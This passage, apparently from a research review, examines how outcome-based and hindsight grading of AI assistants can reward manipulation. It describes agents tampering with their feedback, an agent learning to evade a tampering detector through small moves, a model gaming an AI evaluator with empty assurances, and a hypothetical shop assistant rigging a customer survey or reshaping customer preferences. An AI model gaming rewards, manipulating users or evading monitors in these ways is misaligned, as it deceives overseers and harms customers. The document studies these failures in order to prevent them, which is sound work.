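where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that favors honest forecasts, such as −(F − o)².

Since the oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, it does best by answering as if nobody will read the answer, so it forecasts 20% for the television. Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind a more dangerous oracle that could write a message persuading people to release it. The oracle would gain nothing from such a message, because its episode ends with a reward of 0 before anyone reads the message.

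With 10,000 questions and a 1% chance of erasure, the shop can expect about 100 scored answers and 9,900 it can use. It must not train on the 9,900, even though it will also find out how those events turned out. At this rate, the shop would have to ask a million questions to score as many forecasts as the 10,000 market questions in Turtel and colleagues' experiment. Raising the chance of erasure to 10% gives 1,000 scored answers, but the shop loses 1,000 answers it wanted to read. It also can't skip the erasure when an answer seems important, because the oracle could then learn that important answers are never scored.

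Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a published forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the forecast. A forecaster trained on the outcomes of published forecasts would have raised its forecast for this company to 7.8, which would have raised the profit to 8.88, and so on until both reached 10.5.

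People sometimes want a forecast of what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where a good answer proves false because it leads people to prevent the harm. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its published warnings would lose reward when a warning helped in this way. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. People then don't have to discard real answers, but the answers are presumably only as good as that imagined world.

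### Supervised learning on random episodes

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine-learning terms. In supervised learning, a system learns to match known correct answers. Here the system keeps learning, it has no influence on the correct answers, and training episodes are picked at random after it has answered, so it can't tell in advance which answers will count. Dai quotes an argument by Christiano that a system which behaves well on the scored questions must therefore behave well on the others. A reply in *problems with counterfactual oracles* describes the same split between training episodes, whose output no vulnerable person sees, and use episodes, in which the system doesn't learn.

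Dai at first wrote that reward hacking couldn't happen under these conditions, but later said he had changed his mind. Alex Turner objected in the comments that a physical machine computes the score, and a capable enough oracle might interfere with it. Dai also worried that an oracle might choose answers that benefit a hostile group because it predicts that the group will one day control its training signal.

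A more ordinary problem arises when several organisations run such oracles independently. Suppose two firms have separate oracles that forecast the same share price, each with its own 1% draw. In about 99 of every 100 episodes that the first firm scores, the second firm will have published its forecast as usual. The same is true in reverse, so each oracle learns to predict the price after traders have read the other's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. As a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, separate groups could do the equivalent by accident unless they agreed to share one random draw.

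### Unread advice has no effects to grade

A forecast can be right even if nobody reads it, but a recommendation the customer never sees can't affect which television they buy. The recommendation's quality then makes no difference to the following month, so every possible recommendation has the same expected score and the assistant learns nothing from training. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about medicine, where asking the oracle whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

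The shop could turn its advice into forecasts by asking how satisfied a customer would be with each of three televisions. After an erasure, it would have to give the customer one of the three without consulting the forecasts, then wait a month. A hundred erasures would yield about 33 results per television, but by the rule of thumb given earlier, reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 64 per group. The shop would also be experimenting on its customers, some of whom would get a television that nobody would have recommended.

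Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design does let people act on an answer before they score it, but it restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. To choose among research projects, for example, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. The short list limits how the oracle can influence outcomes, but the oracle still has an incentive to influence them. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

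### Grading an action that the system didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider a system whose actions can interfere with its own feedback. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. It carries out one, and the evaluator grades the other as a proposal for the same situation. Training changes only how likely the graded action is.

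Suppose the shop's assistant can answer plainly, which deserves a grade of 0.7, or flatter the evaluator, which deserves 0.2. Flattery also puts the evaluator in such a good mood that they add 5 points to whatever they grade next.

| Action carried out | Grade for a plain answer | Grade for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Flattery | 5.7 | 5.2 |

In ordinary training, the evaluator grades the action the assistant carried out, so a plain answer earns 0.7 and flattery earns 5.2. With decoupled approval, if the assistant picks each action half the time, plain answers average 3.2 and flattery averages 2.7. The good mood raises both averages by the same amount, so the true difference of 0.5 is preserved.

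The general proof works the same way. With policy gradients, the average change to the system is

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)],

where k is the graded action, δ(k) is the approval it deserves, c is the distortion caused by the action carried out, and ∇ log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. The distortion is independent of k, and these directions average to zero over the policy's own choices, so the part containing c disappears.

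This method requires the distortion to add the same amount to every grade, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the grade only for questions about those same actions. For example, flattery might convince the evaluator that flattery is good service. If that added 5 points to flattery's grade alone, and the assistant flattered with probability p, flattery would average 0.2 + 5p and beat the plain answer once p passed 0.1. They suspect that the method can still work while such actions are rare, but they haven't proved it.

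They tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The approval rows below are for agents trained with policy gradients.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
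| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing later rewards with approval and training myopically produced most of the improvement, before decoupling was added. Agents trained this way didn't set out to tamper, but they did so when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering when agents were trained with policy gradients, but only reduced the rate from 26% to 12% with Q-learning, another algorithm.

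The detector caught 98% of episodes from an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered unnoticed in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling protects a grade from the action carried out, but it gives the evaluator no new information. The customer's verdict on day 30 is about the answer they received, while the evaluator has to grade an answer the customer usually didn't receive. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps with automated approval, far more than people could grade.

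### Giving no credit for changing the customer

A rating on day 30 can be high because the assistant sold a good television or because it talked the customer out of caring about picture quality. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a way to reward the first and ignore the second. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy for a motivated agent to do harm by changing it. Users' preferences are their main example. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the outcome, except those that run through the delicate part.

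Suppose an 8K television would give a customer a satisfaction of 0.7, and a cheaper 4K set would give 0.9 minus m, where m is how much the customer minds the lower resolution. At first m is 0.8, so the 4K set would give 0.1. If the assistant persuades the customer that only snobs care about resolution, m falls to 0.1 and satisfaction with the 4K set rises to 0.8. An ordinary reward on day 30 is therefore higher for persuading the customer (0.8) than for recommending the 8K set (0.7). The path-specific objective calculates satisfaction as if m were still 0.8, so the 4K set scores only 0.1 and the 8K set scores higher.

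In general, the objective scores an action a by

U(a, Z₀),

where U is the total reward and Z₀ is the state the delicate part would have been in after some default action. The action can't affect Z₀, so the system has no control incentive over the customer's preferences. Developers can get Z₀ by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how preferences normally change, or by freezing preferences at their starting point. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that decoupled approval fits the same framework, with the feedback mechanism as the delicate part.

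The system can still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause. In one toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path and earns 1, because its objective would treat the person as still standing there after a push. If the person falls into the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

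Using this with real customers is harder because the shop needs to know how satisfied a customer would have been with the same television and their old preferences, but it can only observe their satisfaction after the persuasion. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify such effects without further assumptions. A simulator can calculate them, but then the reward depends on how the simulator models people's preferences. Someone also has to measure those preferences and decide which ones to protect.

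The approach also assumes that the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it when nobody is trying to change it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the approach with simulated recommendation systems whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An assistant could likewise make customers care less about resolution without gaining anything from it.

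Protecting preferences also removes credit for changing them in ways that people welcome. A language tutor might help a student come to love Spanish, and the student might then practise every day and do well in the exam. If the student's preferences are protected, the tutor gets no credit for results that come from the new enthusiasm. Leaving preferences unprotected would restore that credit, but it would also restore the incentive to manipulate them.

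### Letting outcomes correct the evaluator

The shop could instead keep late outcomes away from the assistant and use them to improve the evaluator. The evaluator would grade each answer on day 0. On day 30, the shop would compare the grades with what happened and correct the evaluator, without revising any old grades. The shop would train the assistant only on foresight feedback, which should get better as the evaluator improves.

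The apple experiment already worked roughly like this. Uesato and colleagues first trained a network on true rewards in a version of the task where agents couldn't tamper with the feedback. The agents then received only that network's predictions as approval. Christiano has proposed a related idea, which Dai describes as a counterfactual oracle that predicts human judgements and then helps to oversee a larger AI system. Its evaluator learns from occasional human judgements, not from later consequences.

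Developers can also use outcomes only as an audit. *AdaptEvo* (2026) compares a process reward, which an AI evaluator gives for how a model works through a task, with how often the model's conclusion matches a reference answer. In one run, the average process reward rose from 0.936 to 0.981 while agreement with the reference fell from 0.569 to 0.455. A run with a different evaluator, Kimi-K3, showed the same pattern under a simplified grading rubric, but in another Kimi-K3 run both scores rose. An audit like this can reveal a problem, but because the runs differed in several ways, it doesn't establish the cause or whether updating the rubric would fix the problem.

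An audit can also come before training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared programming tests with stricter ones to see which tasks would reward wrong programs. The audit's scores for the tasks correlated at 0.80 with how much reward each task later gave to programs that failed the stricter tests. The researchers examined all 2,821 such programs from one family of models and found that only about half were wrong. So the stricter tests produced errors too, and a shop that treated every bad rating on day 30 as proof of a bad answer would presumably make similar ones.

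The evaluator may need to be corrected more than once. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes training in which a learned evaluator judged mathematical proofs when Lean, a proof-checking program, hadn't finished in time. Three such evaluators, kept fixed for 250 training steps, all became less accurate as the model they were grading changed, though at very different rates.

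A small amount of ground truth may be enough to stop a model from gaming its evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an AI evaluator gave favorable answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and add empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. On those prompts, the truth directly affected the grades, as it does after an erasure, and the model could not change which answers were correct.

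### How much of the incentive comes back

Customers' ratings, unlike the answers to reasoning problems, can depend on what the assistant does. In the loyalty-scheme example, the evaluator gave the plain sale an approval of 0.70 and the sale with enrolment 0.68, while enrolled customers' later ratings averaged 0.95. Suppose the shop retrains the evaluator every month, each time moving its approval 5% of the way towards the observed ratings. Approval for enrolment rises to about 0.694 after one month and 0.706 after two. From then on, MONA rewards enrolment more than the plain sale, although the assistant has never received a real rating as its reward.

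With enough retraining, the evaluator becomes a value function for ratings. Repeatedly choosing the actions with the highest predicted value and then updating the predictions is a standard form of reinforcement learning called policy iteration. If the predictions are exact, this process finds the best strategy for the measured outcome, including any hacks that improve it. Retraining only once a month makes the process slower, but it still reaches the same strategy. Farquhar and colleagues saw a related failure when they based approval on a frozen model's later decisions.

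*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the wider problem evaluator–policy co-adaptation. When developers repair an evaluator during training, the model adapts to the repaired version and may redirect or conceal the behavior the repair was meant to stop. The survey argues that this is especially visible when the evaluator is weaker than the model.

The shop could train its evaluator only on sales by human staff or by older assistants, whose ratings the new assistant couldn't have influenced. But the proof experiments suggest the evaluator would then become less accurate as the assistant changed. To keep it accurate, the shop would need to train it on outcomes from the new assistant, which the assistant may have manipulated.

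It probably matters whether this evaluator learns why enrolment raises ratings, as it does for evaluators who predict ratings in advance. A reward model fitted automatically to the ratings wouldn't learn why. Requiring a person to understand each correction would reduce the leak, but it would again limit what the assistant can discover, which worries Silver and Sutton.

Nobody seems to have measured the leak under realistic conditions. The four language-model experiments above used proof checks, tests or reference answers, which a model can't change by giving a different response. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* addresses the question more directly, but in a gridworld with no customers to persuade.

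The four proposals compare as follows, with the shop's numbers where they apply.

| Proposal | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The reward for making a forecast come true | No way to grade unread advice; influence from other published forecasts | With a 1% chance of erasure, 9,900 of 10,000 answers go unscored and people can't read the other 100 |
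| Decoupled approval | The reward for inflating all grades equally | Actions that improve their own grade; the evaluator's mistaken predictions | A grade at each step for an action whose real effects usually never occur |
| Path-specific objective | The reward for changing a protected variable | Side effects on that variable; influence through anything unprotected | Measurements of the variable and a causal model of what would have happened otherwise |
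| Outcomes used only to correct the evaluator | The direct reward for an action's later result | Hacks that the evaluator learns to predict as successes | New outcomes for each correction, after a wait of a month each time |

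## Whether a later judgement is a better judgement

Every proposal to use outcomes, whether in the reward or only to correct the evaluator, assumes that someone who has seen an output's effects can judge it more accurately than someone who hasn't. The later evaluator knows more, but they can also mistake bad luck for bad advice or overestimate how predictable the result was, and the output may have changed what they want.

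### Good advice that turns out badly

Suppose an assistant recommends a bet with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20. On average the bet gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so recommending it is good advice for anyone who can afford the loss. An evaluator who grades the advice by the bet's result will mark it as bad one time in ten, a mistake that an evaluator who knew the odds and graded it in advance would never make.

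Averaging solves this when there are many similar cases. Ten independent bets lose money overall only if at least four of them fail, which happens 1.3% of the time. Thirty lose money overall about one time in 11,000. Training averages in much the same way, because each grade changes the model only slightly. If thousands of customers get this kind of advice, luck slows the training but doesn't push it in the wrong direction.

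That only works if the grades preserve the size of each gain and loss. In Liang and colleagues' method, the evaluator compares two outcomes and picks the better one. Suppose the alternative to the bet is a certain gain of 8, which is better on average. The bet still wins 90% of the comparisons, because 10 is more than 8. If the evaluator always picks the better result, a reward model fitted to these choices will score the bet higher, however many comparisons the developer collects. Turtel and colleagues' forecasts were overconfident for a similar reason, because their algorithm also discarded the size of the difference.

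Averaging also fails when the worst results are too rare to show up. Suppose a recommendation gains 10 almost every time but loses 200,000 one time in 10,000. It loses about 10 on average. In a thousand cases, there is a 90% chance that the disaster never happens and every outcome is graded as good. The developer would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. Until then, only somebody who understands the risk in advance can grade the recommendation correctly.

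The cases also have to be independent. If an assistant tells a million people to buy the same shares, they all gain or lose together. The developer then has a million grades but has observed only one outcome.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that treating outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality is defensible only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has enough information to learn the true probabilities.

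A single bad outcome can still be fair evidence of a bad decision because, as Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, judges often don't know what the decision maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. Outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a reason to deceive the people judging them. The 4K picture is therefore good evidence against the shop's assistant for a customer who can't see the product listing, though an evaluator who has already read the listing learns much less from the picture.

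### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey asked whether people still judge a decision by its outcome when they already have all the relevant information. That would be outcome bias, because the outcome then adds no information about how good the decision was.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they still showed the bias.

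The students might have suspected that the physicians knew something more, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated the decisions from −30 to 30. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The result of the option he turned down also affected his rating. He was rated 15.1 for taking the $200 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Oracle hindsight may therefore have a drawback when the other options involve chance, which the dishwashers' features did not, because the evaluator can be influenced by luck in those options too.

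Two much larger samples show the same bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their plan in advance and showed each of 692 online participants one version of the heart case. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, also includes the case. Its failure version appears to have given a 2% risk of death instead of 8%, which should have made the decision better, yet people rated it lower.

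| Sample | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | Physician | 1.66 | 0.88 |

Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought that outcomes should count, rating their importance above 4 out of 5 on average. Only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). So if a developer tells evaluators to ignore the outcome, many will disagree with the instruction, and those who agree may not manage to follow it.

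### Whether the bias averages out

Outcome bias doesn't necessarily mislead training. Suppose a biased evaluator gives the bet with an average gain of 7 a grade of 8 after a win and −2 after a loss. The bet wins 90% of the time, so its average grade is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2 = 7, the grade it should get.

Now suppose the same evaluator treats every loss as negligence and grades it −33. The average grade falls to 3.9, so a certain gain of 5 would look better than the bet. Grading more cases wouldn't help, because the error is in the average itself. An assistant trained on these grades would learn to avoid advice that could visibly fail, even when the risk was worth taking.

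The experiments can't show which of these is closer to the truth. As Aiyer and colleagues note, everyone who rated the decision in their study and the original knew the result. The difference in ratings between success and failure could come from extra credit for success, extra blame for failure, or both.

### Hindsight bias

In the roulette experiment, everybody knew the odds. An evaluator of real advice usually has to estimate them, and knowing the result can distort the estimate through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

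*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments, first published in 1975. Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some groups were also told that one of the four had happened, and for most of these groups the report was false. English-speaking students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%.

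Across all the events, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, people had to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third, people guessed what uninformed students had said, and the average increase was 8.7 points. The third task is close to what a hindsight evaluator does when deciding what an assistant should have foreseen.

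The reported result also changed which details seemed important. People who were told that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that a television developed a fault might pick out one bad review and wonder why the assistant ignored it.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these findings and two failed ones. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference, although an exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. Both failed attempts also examined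 depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent of each other. The evidence for this form of hindsight bias is therefore weaker than the evidence for outcome bias.

If hindsight bias is as large as Fischhoff found, it wouldn't always make evaluators too harsh. He calculated that learning of an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. Suppose an evaluator doubles the odds of whatever happened to the bet and then grades it fairly on those odds. After a loss, the 10% risk looks like 18%, and the evaluator gives the bet about 4.5. After a win, the risk looks like 5%, and the evaluator gives it about 8.4. The average is about 8.0 instead of 7, so the bet would score higher than a certain gain of 7.5. This bias makes risky advice look better, but treating every loss as negligence made it look worse, so a developer can't correct for the two biases without knowing which is stronger.

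Hindsight bias may also be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) in which the bias appeared alongside better estimates for new objects. An evaluator who studies past outcomes might therefore become better at grading future advice but less fair about advice already given. This is a reason to use outcomes to improve the evaluator rather than to revise old grades.

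### Models as judges

The evaluator is often another language model, and most tests of model judges look for biases other than outcome bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), for example, tested whether judges favor longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers that most people supposedly prefer. Models resisted all the tested biases better when they reasoned before judging, but the paper didn't test for outcome bias.

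*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two studies that are more directly relevant. Almeida and colleagues found that knowing the outcome affected models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than people's. Matsuura and colleagues found that models changed their judgements when shown a patient's complete timeline.

Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck misleads models when they write lessons for later runs. In each of 256 invented tasks, a log showed that one tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and another in 50–70%. A model read about a run in which an agent sensibly chose the better tool, which then failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

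Across 11 recent models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. Qwen 3.8 Max was the most affected, at 39.1%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool when given the lesson. Some of the switches may have been reasonable, since a recent failure can indicate a lasting fault. When the log included a statement that failures were independent, the effect was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 without it.

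Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool happened to work, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool next time in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for models given the irrelevant note. If model judges react to luck in the same lopsided way, their errors won't average out. This is a guess, though, because Nakayashiki tested lessons and choices, not grades.

Instructions helped somewhat. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a different instruction, which was the same after success and failure and let the model recommend no change. Aiyer and colleagues cite work on people by Sezer and colleagues, in which outcome bias shrank when evaluators first considered the decision maker's intentions. A shop could similarly show the evaluator the assistant's information and reasoning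 before revealing the result.

Hiding the result isn't always enough, because an account written later can reveal it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares hospital case texts written at discharge with records from when the patient arrived. Diagnosis was much easier for models with the later texts. The paper treats this gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, so other differences between the texts may account for some of it. Even so, a shop that wants to know whether advice was reasonable on day 0 should give the evaluator the original record rather than a summary from day 30.

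A model judge's training data may also include the result. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that models learn from both news stories and later articles about what happened next. If a developer compares foresight with hindsight on old cases, the judge that isn't told the outcomes may have learned them in training, which would make the comparison understate the difference.

### When the output changes the evaluator

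So far the evaluator has wanted the same things before and after the output. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Instead of one fixed reward function, they use a family of them,

R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and θ stands for the preferences the person has at the time. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the state. The same event can then be good by one set of preferences and bad by another. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing alignment methods may encourage questionable influence in such settings, because those methods assume that preferences stay fixed.

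In an invented example, somebody who values free evenings asks an assistant whether to take a demanding job or a quiet one. A year in either job would shape what they care about. The table shows how they would score each job out of 10.

| Whose preferences | Demanding job | Quiet job |
|---|---|---|
| The person before the advice | 3 | 7 |
| The person after a year in the demanding job | 8 | 4 |
| The person after a year in the quiet job | 2 | 7 |

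Hindsight feedback comes from the person someone became by following the advice. If they would later give a grade of 8 to advice to take a demanding job and 7 to advice to take a quiet one, training favors recommending the demanding job. It does so even though they would have preferred the quiet job both before the advice and after a year in the quiet job. Collecting more grades wouldn't reveal a mistake, because if the advice changes a million people in the same way, they will all approve of it.

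Someone who took a job on an AI's advice and judges that advice a year later has experience of the job, but has also had a year to get used to it and may not want to admit to a bad choice. The advice also helped shape the standard by which they now judge it.

Asking the earlier self instead isn't neutral either. The person hasn't tried either job and may be wrong about how much free evenings matter to them. Family, advertising or last month's conversations with the same assistant may also have shaped their current preferences. If the earlier self always had the final say, an assistant would get no credit for changes that people welcome, like the student's new love of Spanish.

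Whether the later judgement is better depends partly on whether the person has learned something or their values have changed. If the demanding job turns out to finish at five o'clock on most days, the person has learned a fact that their earlier self would have wanted to know. If they just stop caring about their evenings, the later grade doesn't correct a factual mistake. But a score of 8 could reflect either change, and the person may not know which. That also makes it hard to decide which preferences a path-specific objective should protect.

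Later regret is probably more informative than later approval. The assistant's influence would usually make the person more favorable to its advice, so that influence doesn't easily explain a later rejection. The regret could still come from bad luck, as with the losing bet.

### When the later judgement is better

None of these problems applies to the claim about 8K. The television's resolution was already fixed when the assistant described it, so luck played no part. The customer can see that the picture is 4K without judging anyone's reasoning. They also asked for 8K before the assistant said anything, and probably still want it a month later. Liang and colleagues' human study tested purchases of this kind, which is one reason its results favored hindsight so clearly.

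Early judgements also have biases, which outcomes can expose. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compares several advisory systems and finds that a model judge ranked highest the one whose decisions had the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions, in the long, confident prose that model judges tend to rate highly. However, the outcomes came from an oracle built for the test, not from real events, and the paper doesn't claim that other judges would make the same mistake.

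Facts may also reduce a judge's bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) finds that model judges showed stronger biases on alignment data than on fact-related data. It suggests this is because the better answer is more obvious when the question is factual, so a judge's other preferences are less likely to determine the result.

This suggests that developers should ask later evaluators for facts wherever possible. To grade the bet, a developer only needs to ask whether the customer gained 10 or lost 20, and then average the amounts. If asked whether the advice was good, a customer who lost may blame the assistant for the loss. For the television, the shop could ask what resolution the screen has and whether the customer still uses it.

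The later judgement is more accurate if the evaluator can report the output's effect without guessing what was foreseeable, if there are enough independent cases for luck to average out, and if the output hasn't changed the standard the evaluator judges it by.

| Output | Role of luck | Evaluator's standard | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that a television has 8K | None | The customer asked for 8K beforehand | Later |
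| Thousands of forecasts of unrelated events | Averages out | Whether each event happened | Later |
| Advice with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster | Hides the risk in most samples | Stable, since nearly everyone wants to avoid disaster | Earlier, if the evaluator understands the risk |
| Advice about which career to choose | Large for each person | May change because of the advice | Unclear |

Waiting longer tends to make the last two conditions harder to meet, because it adds noise and gives people's preferences more time to change. But slow effects are also the hardest for an evaluator to predict at the end of a chat.

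## Whether hindsight grading rewards influence over the future

Even if the report on day 30 is accurate, grading by it can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose 90% of the shop's customers say they are satisfied. The assistant may have sold them good televisions, or it may have kept unhappy customers away from the survey. Training reinforces its answers in both cases, because the grade is the same.

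Whether hindsight grading rewards influence over the future depends on how an answer can affect its own grade. If an evaluator sees an answer's real effects before grading it, anything the answer changed in the meantime can affect the grade. It makes little difference whether the evaluator or the training algorithm then connects the grade to the answer. Using simulated effects prevents most of these influences, but the assistant can still get a better grade by influencing what the customer decides to buy.

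### From an answer to its grade

Farquhar and colleagues' test for control incentives works for any grading method. It looks for causal chains from an action to its reward.

With foresight feedback, the grade depends on the evaluator's impression of the assistant's answer, so the assistant can gain by being right or by seeming right. The customer's later actions can't affect the grade because it is already final.

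Simulated hindsight adds a second causal chain, in which the answer affects what a simulated customer buys, the purchase affects the simulated month, and the evaluator grades the result. Training then rewards the assistant for controlling the purchase, but not for controlling the real month that follows.

If the shop instead waits for the real month to pass and then grades the day-0 answer separately, it is using Ngo's semi-myopia. The grade now depends on the real purchase, the delivery, the customer's changing tastes, the survey and the evaluator's state of mind on day 30. The assistant could raise its grade by acting on any of them.

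Ordinary long-horizon reward contains this chain too, along with shorter ones to any rewards that the shop gives before day 30.

| Grading method | What training pays the assistant to control | What it doesn't pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The conversation and the evaluator's impression of it | Anything after the grade |
| Simulated hindsight | The simulated customer's decision, and the evaluator's impression if they read the chat | Real events after the chat |
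| Real hindsight, one score per action | Any real event up to day 30 that affects the evaluator's view, including changes in the evaluator | Anything after day 30 |
| Ordinary long-horizon reward | The same events, plus any that affect earlier rewards | Anything after the last reward |

Some of these incentives are welcome. The shop wants its assistant to influence whether customers end up with a television they like. But the same grade also rewards tampering with the survey, and a control incentive exists in both cases. The test shows only whether such an incentive exists. It doesn't measure how easily the assistant could affect a variable or how much the grade would change, and both matter for what training is likely to find.

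### Each grade misses what the other catches

Suppose the assistant could give one of three kinds of advice. The grades are invented.

| Advice | Foresight grade | Hindsight grade |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter the customer and call their first choice perfect | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Explain honestly which sets are suitable | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Recommend a mediocre set and quietly arrange for the survey to skip anyone who complains | 0.4 | 0.95 |

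The honest advice is the only option the shop would want if it knew everything. It still ranks second under both methods, behind the flattery when graders use foresight and behind the tampering when they use hindsight.

Each method ranks last the output that the other wrongly favours. An evaluator grading in hindsight catches the flattery because the customer is unhappy with the television. One grading with foresight marks down the tampering even if they don't recognise it, because a mediocre recommendation and an odd change to the survey don't look like good service. David Lindner made a similar point about multi-step reward hacking when talking to Filan. He expects the preparatory steps to look strange to people, who would then score them below an ordinary good step without having to work out the plan.

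One option is to average the two grades, giving hindsight weight w and foresight weight 1 − w. The honest advice then scores highest when w is between about 0.18 and 0.44. At w = 0.3, for example, honest advice scores 0.63, tampering 0.565 and flattery 0.42.

But that range exists only because the tampering looks fairly bad at first. If the tampering's foresight grade were 0.58, honesty would beat flattery only if w were above 0.18, and beat tampering only if w were below about 0.07, so no weight would give honesty the highest grade. A more capable assistant would presumably be better at making its preparations look ordinary. The shop also couldn't choose the weight by checking which one gave the best results on day 30, because the tampering affects those results.

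### Watching first and scoring each action afterwards

Ngo argued about semi-myopia in 2020 with Rohin Shah, who later helped develop MONA. Ngo had criticised myopic training for making evaluators judge actions before seeing their consequences. He pointed out that it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft, and a startup idea after somebody has tried it.

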